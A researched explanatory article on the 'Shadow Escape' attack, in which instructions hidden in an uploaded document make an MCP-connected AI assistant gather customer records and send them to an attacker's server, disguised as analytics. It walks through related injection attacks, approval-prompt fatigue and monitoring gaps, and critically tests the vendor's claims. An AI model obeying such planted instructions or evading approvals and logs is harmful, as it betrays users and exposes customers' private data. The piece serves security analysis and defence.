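# Shadow Escape: data theft through AI assistants connected by the Model Context Protocol

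## The protocol, the weakness and the October 2025 disclosure

Shadow Escape is an attack on AI assistants that can look up company records. An attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking document. When an employee gives the document to the assistant, the assistant follows the hidden instructions, collecting private data and sending it to a server the attacker controls. The security company Operant AI described and named the attack in October 2025.

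The attack works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants use outside data sources and tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced MCP in November 2024, according to *MCP Server Security* by the security firm Praetorian. Before that, a company that wanted an assistant to search its customer database usually had to write a connector for that specific assistant and database. With MCP, it writes one connector that any assistant supporting the protocol can use. *Inside the AI-Supply-Chain*, a trade report on Shadow Escape from Enterprise Security Tech, contrasts older chatbots, which had no access to company data, with chatbots connected to a database, a file system and other software.

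### How an assistant reaches company records

An insurance company might use an AI assistant for customer service. An employee types questions into a chat application, called the host in MCP, which passes text to a language model and displays the replies. The host runs one or more clients, each connected to one MCP server, a program that offers the assistant tools or data. The insurer might run one server for its customer database, another for its claims system, and another that can send email or make web requests.

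When a client connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool accepts. The host adds these entries to the text the model reads.

Suppose the employee asks whether the insurer has paid a certain claim. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, a request to run one function of an MCP server, with the claim number filled in. The host recognises the call, in some products asks the employee to approve it, and hands it to the client, which forwards it to the server. The server runs the query and returns the result, usually as text. The host appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation, which now contains the employee's question, the tool call and the claims record. The model then either writes an answer or makes another call.

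This loop can run many times on a single question. If the claims record contains a policy number, the assistant may use it to look up the policyholder in the customer database without being asked. Much of these assistants' value comes from such follow-up lookups. Every result, whichever system it comes from, is added to the same running text as the employee's own words. The host extracts the text of an uploaded document and adds it there directly.

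The assistant can reach only the data available to the account that the server uses to log in to the database. Some companies pass along the employee's own login, so the assistant can open only what the employee could. Others give the server a single service account for everybody, which is easier to set up and often has much wider access. The assistant can then fetch records that the user has no right to see, unless the server adds its own checks. In both cases, the database logs the query as authorised.

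In its press release, reproduced in CIOL's *Operant AI uncovers ‘Shadow Escape’, a zero-click agentic AI exploit*, Operant stressed that the whole attack takes place inside authenticated sessions that use legitimate credentials. This fairly describes how MCP works and explains why a tool that looks for intruders might find none.

Norm Hardy described the same kind of problem in 1988, in a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file for its own bookkeeping. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds authority from one party and uses it for another. An assistant connected through MCP is in the same position, except that the person misdirecting it may have no account at the company and needs only a document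 that somebody there will open.

Shadow Escape can work even when the MCP servers are sound, because the hostile text arrives in the material the assistant reads. Praetorian studied a different danger and found that attackers can exploit both locally hosted and third-party servers to run code of their choosing and take data. A company could vet all its servers against that danger and still be open to Shadow Escape.

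### Why the model follows text it was only meant to read

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$ include the operator's instructions, the employee's question, the uploaded document and the database results, and the formula has no separate term for who wrote which part. Hosts insert markers that label text as the operator's, the user's or a tool result, and developers train their models to obey the first two and treat the rest as information. But the markers are also tokens, and the training produces a tendency, possibly a strong one. The software doesn't enforce it as a rule, so an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that gets past it.

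Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, for which programmers found a clean fix. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into, say, a name field, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the data separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, and the data that arrives afterwards can't change that structure. A language model has no such step because it processes the command and the data together.

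Better labelling would still leave a problem, because people often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. Hackread's *Shadow Escape 0-Click Attack in AI Assistants Puts Trillions of Records* lists an employee onboarding manual among the carriers Operant proposed for its attack. Such a manual consists mostly of instructions, and a new employee who uploads it and asks for help with the first week's tasks wants the assistant to follow them. The attacker's passage differs from the rest in who wrote it and why, and the model has to infer both from the wording.

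Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text like this, which makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, when the typical attacker was a user typing into a chatbot. In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They defined it as placing prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve, so the attacker needs no access to the application. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they listed data theft among the consequences. In one demonstration, text planted in a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to persuade its user to reveal personal details.

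That was 21 months before Anthropic announced MCP. Assistants can now do much more once they have read the planted text. Bing Chat could search the web and talk to its user, whereas the insurer's assistant can open the customer database. Companies that run such assistants have noticed the change. Darktrace's *Testing a prompt injection attack against an enterprise AI agent* begins with a customer whose agent, built on Google's Gemini, could read incoming email and internal data. The customer wanted to know what would stop an attacker from hiding instructions in a message.

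Shadow Escape fits the 2023 definition of indirect prompt injection. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) classed it as a prompt injection attack in a briefing for security executives. Operant distinguished it from "traditional prompt injection" on the ground that it requires no user error or phishing. That distinction is hard to maintain for indirect prompt injection, because the definition by Greshake and colleagues does not require a user's mistake, and asking an assistant to read a web page is no more of a mistake than uploading a manual.

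### What Operant released

Operant presented Shadow Escape in a press release, a blog post and a demonstration video. The exact day of the disclosure in October 2025 is uncertain, but it was public by the 31st, when Cloudflare's briefing summarised it and linked to an article in Cyber Security News.

The press coverage adds little evidence to Operant's own account. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, carried the release with few additions. The summary on the Indian edition of CRN, a trade publication, opens in nearly the same words, so the two count as one source. Hackread worked from the blog post, which Operant had shared with it, and described the video. Enterprise Security Tech repeated Operant's account and added an outside comment.

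Vrajesh Bhavsar, Operant's co-founder and chief executive, argued in the release that standard MCP configurations open companies to attacks that traditional security controls cannot reach. Priyanka Tembey, co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote that the common thread is the protocol rather than any particular assistant, and that the technique would work on any assistant that uses MCP to connect to databases, file systems or other software. According to a funding announcement by Operant AI (2024), the two worked together at Qualcomm Research on using machine learning to secure Android apps; Bhavsar had built security functions for the iPhone at Apple, and Tembey, who has a doctorate in computer science, had designed a cloud product at VMware.

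The release described the attack in three stages: infiltration, discovery and exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data to a place the attacker controls). It named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the assistants affected, and said that trillions of private records were at risk and that Operant had reported the issue to OpenAI. It also called the attack zero-click, meaning it needs no mistake or unusual action by the victim.

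The video is the closest thing to evidence in this material. As Hackread describes it, a simple request for customer details escalates until the assistant has displayed sensitive records and sent them to a malicious server. Such a recording can show that the chain worked at least once in a setup Operant chose, but not how often it works or on which products. The reports in CIOL, Hackread and Enterprise Security Tech don't give the model version, a list of the MCP servers involved, those servers' permissions or the number of failed attempts. The permissions matter because a company with tighter settings would learn little about its own risk from a demonstration that used a service account with unrestricted access, allowed web requests and had no approval step.

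The outside comment came from Roger Grimes, an adviser at the security-training company KnowBe4. He told Enterprise Security Tech that he knew of at least one similar attack, on a more popular AI tool, that its finder had not yet published. He predicted thousands more over the next few years. His comment is informed opinion, and he did not report having tried Shadow Escape.

### What Operant sells

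On 16 June 2025, about four months before the Shadow Escape disclosure, Operant launched MCP Gateway, a product for this problem. The software catalogues a company's MCP servers and tools, monitors the data passing through them and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. In the launch release, Operant AI (2025) called the spread of open-source MCP servers one of the most significant security challenges facing enterprises.

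Operant's October advice on Shadow Escape closely matches the product features in its June release. In October it advised companies to set up "MCP trust zones" that block untrusted connections in real time, to monitor sensitive data with automatic redaction, and to review access to MCP tools on the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The June release lists trust zones with live blocking, automatic redaction and least-privilege controls as features of MCP Gateway. The October advice to audit every assistant with MCP access also corresponds to the product's automatic catalogue.

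Operant AI launched another product, Agent Protector, in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Operant AI debuts Agent Protector to secure autonomous AI agents at scale* (2026), it tracks the sequence of an agent's tool calls and looks for signs of exfiltration before the data leaves. In May, Operant AI (2026) announced Endpoint Protector, which keeps a register of the AI tools and MCP servers in use across a company, including unapproved ones.

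Operant is a small company trying to stand out in a crowded market. By February 2026 it had raised $13.5 million, all of it after its public launch, which SecurityWeek's *Operant AI Lands $10M Investment to Boost Runtime Protection for Cloud* dates to April 2023. Its commercial interest is a reason for caution about the claims that only Operant vouches for, above all how many records are exposed and how new the technique is. It isn't a reason to dismiss the attack itself, since security companies discover a large share of known flaws and the mechanism behind Shadow Escape rests on research by people with no stake in Operant.

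It may also bear on the release's most prominent endorsement, which comes from Donna Dodson, whom it identifies as the former chief of cybersecurity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Dodson called the attack proof of how critical it is to secure MCP and praised Operant's ability to detect and block such attacks. Aspen Digital's profile *Donna Dodson* confirms her NIST role, giving her title as Chief Cybersecurity Advisor. It also lists her as a partner at SineWave Ventures, where her work includes supporting the companies the firm invests in. SineWave co-led Operant's $10 million funding round in September 2024, and another SineWave partner, Patricia Muoio, joined Operant's board as part of the deal.

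It is unclear whether Dodson was already a SineWave partner when the attack was disclosed in October 2025. The profile is undated, and Invary (2026), another security company, described her as "currently" a partner in a May 2026 announcement. Neither source lists a post at Operant itself. If she was already a partner at the time of the disclosure, the release presented someone from one of Operant's lead investors as a former government official and left out the connection. If she joined later, there was no such connection to disclose. In either case, the quotation praises a product and does not indicate that Dodson had examined the attack independently.

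## How the attack moves from a document to an outside server

Suppose a new customer-service employee at the insurer wants help with an unfamiliar claims procedure, finds a PDF guide online, and uploads it to the company's assistant. Hackread lists PDFs downloaded from the internet among the attack's carriers. Most of this guide is useful, but an attacker has added a hidden passage.

### Infiltration

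According to Operant's announcement, as CIOL printed it, the attacker embeds the instructions "invisibly" in documents that pass standard security scans. This is plausible because malware scanners check for harmful code, or for features that let a file run code, and plain English text contains neither. DQ Channels' *Inside Shadow Escape*, another version of the announcement, refers to malicious code in the document, but the attack needs only text.

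An attacker can hide text from a human reader by making it white on a white page, or by using characters that most programs don't display. The host extracts the text and usually discards its colour and size, so the model reads the hidden passage along with the rest. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the invisible-character method on Claude in 2025, but put the characters in a tool's description instead of a document. The interface displayed nothing unusual, and Claude followed the hidden instructions. None of the accounts of Shadow Escape names the method Operant used.

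At this stage the assistant might only summarise the guide. The employee sees an uploaded file and an ordinary reply. The hidden passage stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again at every later step.

### Discovery

The employee then asks for a customer's details. The assistant would normally make one tool call and get one record back, but in Operant's account it goes on to search other connected systems without being asked. According to Enterprise Security Tech, these systems include customer-management software, databases and file shares, including sources the employee may not know exist. Hackread reports that the results range from names and addresses to credit card numbers and medical identifiers.

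The "why" behind the assistant's widening search is unclear. Hackread writes that the hidden instructions tell the assistant to gather data, but also that the assistant cross-references databases automatically because its makers designed it to be helpful. In Enterprise Security Tech's step-by-step account, the discovery of data comes before the hidden instruction. If the assistant over-collects by itself, the insurer has a problem even without an attacker, and screening documents won't help. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) treats this as a separate threat, in which an agent makes valid calls and follows the available policies but still discloses sensitive data.

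The assistant displays the private records it found to whoever is using it. Operant describes this as the first of two harms and says it violates US health-privacy and payment-card rules. At the insurer, the employee would see records they couldn't already access only if the server logs in with a shared service account and not as the employee. Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and compliance products, report that organisations often share one access token among all staff and that many MCP servers can't distinguish between users' roles.

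The tool's design also affects how easily the assistant can collect records in bulk. Errico and colleagues cite the official MCP server for Snowflake, a data-storage service, which offers a tool that accepts any database query. With a tool like that, the insurer's assistant could request thousands of customer records at once. If the tool returned only one record per policy number, the assistant would need thousands of policy numbers and a separate call for each.

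### Exfiltration

The conversation now contains the collected records and the hidden passage, which specifies where to send them. The assistant writes another tool call with the records as its input. Enterprise Security Tech mentions a web request or a data interface as possible routes. Operant says the instructions disguise the transfer as routine performance tracking or an analytics upload. That label could make the request look like normal work to the model or to a person glancing at an approval prompt or a log.

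The tool sends the data and returns a short confirmation. The employee gets an answer about the customer and, according to Operant, sees no sign of the transfer. Whether the transfer is visible depends on the host, since some chat applications show each tool call as it happens. The second harm is now complete, because an outsider has the records. Operant says in its announcement that the records go to the "dark web", but Hackread describes the demonstration as ending at a malicious server. Offering the data for sale would be a further step.

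### What has to go right for the attacker

The theft succeeds only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model reads the hidden passage. Some hosts search a long document and give the model only the parts that seem relevant to the question, which may leave the passage out.
2. The model obeys it, and keeps obeying through every query and transfer.
3. The account behind the MCP server can reach the records.
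4. An outbound channel exists, meaning some way for the assistant to send data outside the organisation.
5. No approval step stops the call.

An assistant can show records to the wrong employee without an outbound channel. If it retrieves more records than it needs without being prompted to, this exposure doesn't require a hidden passage in a document either.

Errico and colleagues describe a similar chain in a customer-support agent. A customer's support ticket contains the instructions, a data warehouse holds the sensitive data, and a web address receives the stolen data. The attacker has no access to the company's systems and uses the agent to connect them. The data can also leave through email or cloud storage.

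A company may not know that it has an outbound channel. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes a hidden way to send data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code, even though ChatGPT presents outbound sharing as restricted and blocks direct internet access from that environment. According to the published accounts, Shadow Escape needs no such flaw because it uses tools the company has deliberately connected.

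### How approval prompts work, and how they wear out

An approval prompt is a dialog box in which the host asks the user to allow a tool call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, published in November, a month after the disclosure, recommends this check but does not require it. Its wording is that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny tool calls, and technical standards use "MUST" for requirements. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has the same wording, and both versions leave the design of the prompt to the host's developers.

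AI assistants differ in how often they ask users to approve tool use. Schulz, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *MCP*, tested Claude Desktop for the security company HiddenLayer in April and found that it asked for approval the first time it used a tool in a chat, then applied the answer to later requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, let the user approve a tool for the rest of the session. Embrace The Red reported the same year that Claude asked before every MCP tool call, but not before using Anthropic's built-in tools such as search, and that GitHub Copilot had an "Always Allow" option. The two descriptions of Claude conflict, possibly because the testers used different versions or settings.

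Whether Shadow Escape works could depend on whether users must approve every tool call or each tool only once. If every call needed approval, the insurer's employee would have a chance to notice customer records being sent to an unfamiliar address. But if one approval covered all later calls, whatever their inputs, an employee who had already used the web-request tool in the chat would see no prompt when it sent the records.

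In a demonstration by Schulz and colleagues, a user asked Claude Desktop to help review a tax document containing hidden instructions. Claude used one MCP server to download the document and another to save it, and the user approved the tools for those purposes. Following the hidden instructions, Claude then read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker inside a web address. Claude already had the permissions it needed, so no further approval prompt appeared. The demonstration came six months before Shadow Escape and supports its central mechanism.

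Schulz and colleagues describe users who tire of frequent approval prompts and choose "Allow All". Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, report that users sometimes accept several tool calls automatically without checking the inputs or outputs. Still, Embrace The Red judged that asking before each call makes attacks much harder to carry out at scale, because the attacker needs a careless click from every victim.

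Some clients try to ask for approval less often by using labels that servers attach to their tools. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming assistant, uses these labels to decide when to ask. One label marks tools that only read data, and another marks tools that interact with outside systems. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers call the labels hints and tell clients not to trust them unless they come from a trusted server.

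Even with accurate labels, a client that skipped the prompt for every read-only tool would let the whole discovery stage run without asking the user. It might also let data out, because a tool that fetches web pages appears to be read-only, but the address it requests can contain stolen records, as in the tax-document demonstration.

### What the accounts of the demonstration leave out

Schulz and colleagues named the client and tools in their demonstration and explained why no further prompt appeared. The published accounts of Operant's video are much less specific. Hackread quotes Operant's blog post as saying the attack works through "standard MCP setups and default MCP permissioning". But the protocol has no single default for approvals, because each host sets its own. The phrase could describe a host that requires approval once per tool, a host that never requires it, or a database account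 with wide access.

Like the other three reports, DQ Channels leaves out the model version, the MCP servers and their permissions. All four also omit:

- the approval settings
- any prompts that appeared, and whether someone clicked through them
- the number of records that left
- the success rate over repeated trials

The most serious omission is the approval settings. If the person in the video approved the sending tool in advance, or clicked "allow" during the recording, the attack depended on a user action that Operant's description leaves out. The next most serious omission is the success rate. A model that follows the hidden passage once in 200 attempts poses less risk than one that follows it every time, although an attacker who can plant many documents might succeed with either.

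### Could an entire dataset leave this way?

Operant says the assistant transmits "entire datasets". A rough calculation helps to test this. The figures here are assumptions for illustration and don't come from the demonstration. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 customer records and each takes up 60 tokens, enough for a name, an address and a few identifying numbers:

$$10{,}000 \text{ records} \times 60 \text{ tokens per record} = 600{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

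The model has to read all of these tokens when the database returns them. If it then copies the records into an outgoing tool call, it also has to write them, which brings the total to 1.2 million. In late 2025, many commercial models could take in a few hundred thousand tokens at once, and some about a million, so the job would probably have to run in batches.

With 500 records per batch, the assistant would need 20 queries and 20 transfers. Each batch would add 60,000 tokens to the conversation, half of them read and half written. A model with room for 400,000 tokens could hold only six batches, or 3,000 records. The host might then drop older text to make space, which could include the uploaded guide with the attacker's instructions.

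The model would also have to comply with the attack at each of the 40 calls. If it had a 98% chance of complying at each call, independently of the others, it would complete all 40 about 45% of the time ($0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$). At an assumed 100 tokens per second, it would take 100 minutes to copy out 600,000 tokens, and an employee waiting for one customer's address would notice the delay. Copying 100 records would take one minute.

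Larger thefts become practical if the data can bypass the model. Some tools can export a query result to a file, and others can upload a file by name. An assistant connected to both could move a million records with two short calls. The example by Errico and colleagues works this way, with a support ticket that contains instructions for the agent to pack logs into a compressed file and upload it. Whether stealing "entire datasets" is realistic therefore depends on the connectors, which the accounts of Operant's demonstration don't list. Without an export tool, a theft of dozens or hundreds of records is much more plausible, and even that would be a serious breach if the data were medical or financial.

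### Why monitoring may miss the transfer

In a later product announcement carried by IT Voice, Operant used "shadow escape" for agents that try to break out of their security boundaries. The attack it described in October is harder to spot because the assistant stays within its boundaries.

A firewall registers a permitted program opening an encrypted connection to an outside address, which such programs do all day. Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing material for patterns such as Social Security numbers, but encryption hides them unless the company decrypts the traffic for inspection or scans the material beforehand. The database's records may not help either, since it logs the queries as authorised. Errico and colleagues warn that logging may fail to detect attacks that resemble legitimate use. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026),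 also concludes that established defences don't adequately address the risks of such systems.

If the assistant runs on its vendor's servers, the data can be sent from there without crossing the company's network. White Cloud Security's *ShadowLeak* (2026) describes an earlier attack on ChatGPT that worked this way, so the victim's network and device monitoring could not detect it.

Operant overstates the case when it calls the attack "invisible" to conventional security methods, at least for an assistant whose traffic the company can inspect. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but a firewall can still record its size and destination, and an address that nobody at the insurer has contacted before may stand out. The host handles each tool call in readable form, so a log kept there can capture both the records and their destination. Errico and colleagues recommend scanning for sensitive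 data at the host, limiting the tokens each user can process, and raising an alert when volumes jump. If an employee's sessions usually involve a few thousand tokens, the attack would trigger that alert long before it reached 600,000 tokens, though a theft of 20 records might not trigger it.

Many companies lack complete logs of this kind. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists limited audit logging among the weaknesses the NSA found. Anthropic now gives companies access to Claude Code session transcripts, but these omit local configurations and activity on other companies' models, according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026). Some companies route tool calls through a gateway that inspects them, but The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) reports that agents inside online business software can bypass it. Shared access tokens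 also make an investigation harder, because the log records every employee's queries under the same name.

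## Testing the claims about reach and novelty

Operant claimed that Shadow Escape was a new kind of attack, required nothing of the victim, worked on any assistant using MCP, and put trillions of records at risk. These claims can be compared with several similar attacks that researchers had published by October 2025.

### "Unlike traditional prompt injection"

Shadow Escape closely matches indirect prompt injection, though Operant is right that it differs from "traditional" prompt injection if that means a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues' list of ways to deliver a hostile prompt includes hiding it from human readers and getting users to enter it themselves without realising, for example by copying text from the attacker's website. Shadow Escape combines the two when an employee uploads a guide containing an invisible passage.

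MCP gives the planted text one standard route to many systems. Because the model works out the tool calls itself, the attacker doesn't need to know the names or organisation of the insurer's databases. A general request for customer data might work at an insurer, a hospital and a bank. This makes the attack more dangerous, but the technique is the same.

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an assistant has all three, someone who controls the content may be able to steal the data. In Shadow Escape, the customer database provides the private data, the uploaded guide is the untrusted content, and the web-request tool sends the data out.

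MCP makes it easy to assemble this combination by accident. Suppose the insurer approves four servers that can read private records and three that can send data out. A reviewer who checks each server separately may find nothing wrong. But together the servers form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs that can both read private records and send them out, and any uploaded document can complete the trifecta.

Sometimes an attack needs only one MCP server. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) described an attack they built at the security company Cato Networks. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hostile instructions to a company that uses Jira, Atlassian's ticketing software. When a support engineer asks an AI assistant to process the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions and writes internal data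 into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison called this a classic case of the trifecta and judged any MCP server with all three ingredients "insecure by design".

### "Zero-click"

In Shadow Escape, an employee uploads a file and asks a question, so the attack isn't zero-click in the sense familiar from phone spyware. Such spyware can infect a phone through an incoming message while the owner does nothing.

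Security companies often use "zero-click" more loosely for AI assistants. Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* defines it as requiring no action outside the victim's normal workflow, and gives asking an assistant a routine question as an example. Uploading a manual to get help with it is also normal work, so Operant has a good case for calling Shadow Escape zero-click under this definition. But Adversa AI also describes the victims on its list as having "approved nothing". Shadow Escape would not fit that description if the person in Operant's video clicked "allow" on a tool call, and the published accounts don't mention the approval settings.

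A third definition falls between these two, in which the victim may use the assistant but never handles the hostile material. One example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The attacker sends one email, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot searches the mailbox for relevant material, finds the email and follows the instructions in it.

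Lakera, another security company, built an attack of this kind using MCP. It targeted a developer using Cursor, an AI programming assistant, with an MCP server for Google Docs. Google lets anyone share a document without notifying the recipient, so an attacker can flood a company with files with titles like "Meeting Notes". When the developer asks Cursor for the latest technical requirements, Cursor may retrieve one of these files, then download and run the attacker's program. In Lakera's demonstration, the program stole passwords and access keys and gave the attacker a way back into the computer.

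Another attack with a Google Doc is harder to classify. In August 2025 Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated it on ChatGPT, with a prompt hidden in the document in tiny white text. ChatGPT had access to the victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked for a summary of a meeting, the prompt made ChatGPT search the Drive for access keys and send them out in the web address of an image. Bargury called this zero-click because the attacker needs only the victim's email address to share the file. Lakera, however, counts it among attacks that assume the victim passes the document to the assistant directly.

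| Attack | What the victim does | Does nothing at all | Never handles the hostile material | Does only normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot a work question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lakera's shared documents | Asks Cursor to find a specification | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zenity's Google Doc | Asks ChatGPT for a summary | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Atlassian support ticket | Asks an assistant to process the ticket | No | No | Yes |
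| Shadow Escape | Uploads a document and asks a question | No | No | Yes, if no approval was needed |

An attacker using EchoLeak can choose a victim and email them the hostile text, whereas one using Shadow Escape needs an employee to obtain a document, trust it and upload it. Operant says Shadow Escape needs no phishing, which is true if the employee finds the document through a web search. But an attacker targeting a particular company would probably have to send someone there the document under a pretext, which is very close to phishing.

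### "The first known zero-click agentic exploit"

The claim that Shadow Escape is the first known zero-click agentic exploit targeting MCP comes from a Geekflare news report, *New zero-click AI attack “Shadow Escape” could quietly steal company data*, which doesn't attribute the words to Operant. The release, as CIOL printed it, calls Shadow Escape "a fundamentally new attack path". That is a bigger claim, because the first such exploit could still use an old technique.

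EchoLeak and Zenity's Google Doc attack don't refute the narrower claim, because neither used MCP. The Atlassian attack did use MCP, and Waizel and colleagues published it on 19 June 2025, four months before Shadow Escape. That was only the month after Atlassian introduced its MCP server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. They didn't call their attack zero-click, but the engineer in it does no more than the employee in Shadow Escape, since both give an assistant hostile material in the course of their jobs.

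Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* described a "0click" attack through MCP more than two months before Operant's disclosure. In the attack, Cursor reads a hostile Jira ticket through an MCP server, and the ticket makes it send out secrets from a code repository or from the user's computer. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) dates Zenity's publication to 1 August 2025 and classes the attack as indirect prompt injection.

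Lakera's attack can't serve as a precedent in the same way, because it may have been published before or after Shadow Escape. Lakera's post has no date, but it cites Zenity's attack on ChatGPT, so it came out after that.

The tax-document demonstration by Schulz and colleagues, from April 2025, is older than any of these. It relied on approvals the user had already given, so it might not count as zero-click under a definition that excludes attacks relying on such approvals. We don't know whether Shadow Escape would meet that definition.

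Operant's method of getting the data out was already public, so a narrower claim to a first would have to rest on the kind of data taken. Its demonstration used customer records, while Zenity's Jira attack took developers' secrets and the Atlassian attack took data from a ticketing system. That difference would matter to attackers and regulators, but it comes from what the targeted company had connected to the assistant.

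Cato, Lakera and Zenity also sell security products, so they have the same incentive as Operant to give an attack a memorable name. Waizel and colleagues called theirs "Living Off AI", but neither the incentive nor the name affects the dates.

### "Any AI assistant using MCP"

Tembey's claim that the technique works on any assistant connected through MCP has a sound basis, because no current model reliably ignores hostile instructions. Atlassian similarly warns its customers that letting AI agents act for people through MCP carries inherent risks, including prompt injection.

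Later evidence also suggests the problem is widespread. In August 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. According to The Hacker News (2026), PromptArmor said an uploaded file was enough to make Rovo gather internal data and send it out in a web request, without a separate approval step. The attack still worked with Rovo's web search turned off. It is close to the chain Operant described, on a product Operant hadn't named. A second company, Varonis, independently got Rovo to leak data by a different route.

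Even so, an attack that exploits a weakness in a shared design may not succeed on every product. Cursor normally asks before it runs a command, but Lakera's attack ran without interruption because the developer had told Cursor to stop asking about Python programs. With the default setting, Cursor would have asked first, and the developer could have refused. Another model might have ignored the document's instructions.

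Operant would need to report a test on each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to show that Shadow Escape works on all three, but the press accounts describe only one demonstration. Operant may have tested them all. Still, the published evidence supports saying only that these products "could be exposed", not that they "can be exploited".

DQ Channels quotes Bhavsar as saying, "The risk lies not in the model, but in the protocol." This is doubtful, because EchoLeak and Zenity's Google Doc attack produced the same kind of theft without MCP. Even with MCP, the theft needs an outbound channel and a model that follows the attacker's instructions.

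Bhavsar could argue more convincingly that MCP makes dangerous combinations common and leaves the safeguards to others. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the protocol's July 2026 revision moved even more responsibility for enforcement to developers and to the systems at each end of the connection. If so, the risk will vary more from one product to the next, which makes a claim about "any" assistant harder to support.

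### "Trillions" of records

In its release, Operant estimated that trillions of private records "may be at risk of exposure". In the blog post it shared with Hackread, it made the stronger claim that records were already being stolen through Shadow Escape, and said that the number "being exfiltrated to the dark web" this way "right now could easily be in the trillions".

One trillion records is about 120 for every person alive. Whether that many could be at risk depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one row in a database, 120 isn't many, because a customer who has paid the insurer monthly for ten years has 120 payment records there alone. If it is one person's file at one company, a trillion is much harder to believe.

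The rows would also have to be within reach of an assistant that an attacker could exploit. If 10,000 companies had such assistants, each would need to expose 100 million records on average to reach one trillion:

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{records}}{10^{4}\ \text{companies}} = 10^{8}\ \text{records per company}$$

A large bank could have that many rows, but most companies wouldn't. The number of companies and the share of their data that assistants can reach are both guesses here. Operant would need figures for both to make its estimate, but neither the release nor the press coverage gives any. The claim that trillions of records may be at risk could be true if we count rows generously, but we can't check it.

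The claim about thefts in progress is not credible. Using the same assumptions as before (60 tokens per record and 100 tokens per second), copying one trillion records through a model would take:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 60}{100} = 6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 19{,}000\ \text{years}$$

To steal one trillion records, about 19,000 hijacked assistants would have to copy day and night for a year, which is longer than MCP had existed in October 2025. Tools that export whole files would avoid this limit. But one trillion is more than 300 times the three billion accounts affected by the 2013 Yahoo breach, one of the largest known. It is hard to see how thefts on that scale could have gone unnoticed once the data was on sale.

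None of the press accounts of Shadow Escape identifies a victim. OffSeq's *New Shadow Escape 0-Click Attack in AI Assistants*, an entry in a list of security threats, rates the attack as medium severity and reports no known use of it outside demonstrations. This is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, because the entry doesn't explain how anyone looked for them. Theft through an authorised assistant can also be hard to detect, so a few cases may well have gone unnoticed.

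The number became even less plausible as the press repeated it. Hackread's summary refers to stealing "trillions of SSNs" (US Social Security numbers), but SSNs have nine digits, so at most a billion different ones are possible.

### "Nearly 80% of enterprises"

To show how many companies might be exposed, Operant cited the 2025 Technology Trends Outlook from the consulting firm McKinsey. According to the version of the release that CIOL printed, nearly 80% of enterprises use "generative or agentic AI assistants for critical business functions", and many of these assistants depend on MCP.

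The figure probably comes from a different McKinsey publication, *The state of AI*, in which 78% of survey respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. That included older analytical AI, such as software that forecasts demand. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the figure was 71%. The question covered any business function, critical or not, so a company whose marketing department drafted advertisements with a chatbot would have counted.

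A bigger problem is that McKinsey surveyed its 1,491 respondents in July 2024, four months before Anthropic announced MCP. None of the AI use they reported could have depended on the protocol.

McKinsey may be partly to blame for the confusion. Its *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* states that more than 78% of companies use generative AI in at least one function, up from 55% a year earlier, but in the original survey report both figures are for AI of any kind. Operant could have taken "generative" from that sentence in good faith, but "agentic" and "critical" must have come from elsewhere. DQ Channels went further by dropping "generative", so that nearly 80% of enterprises appeared to use agentic assistants for "mission-critical operations".

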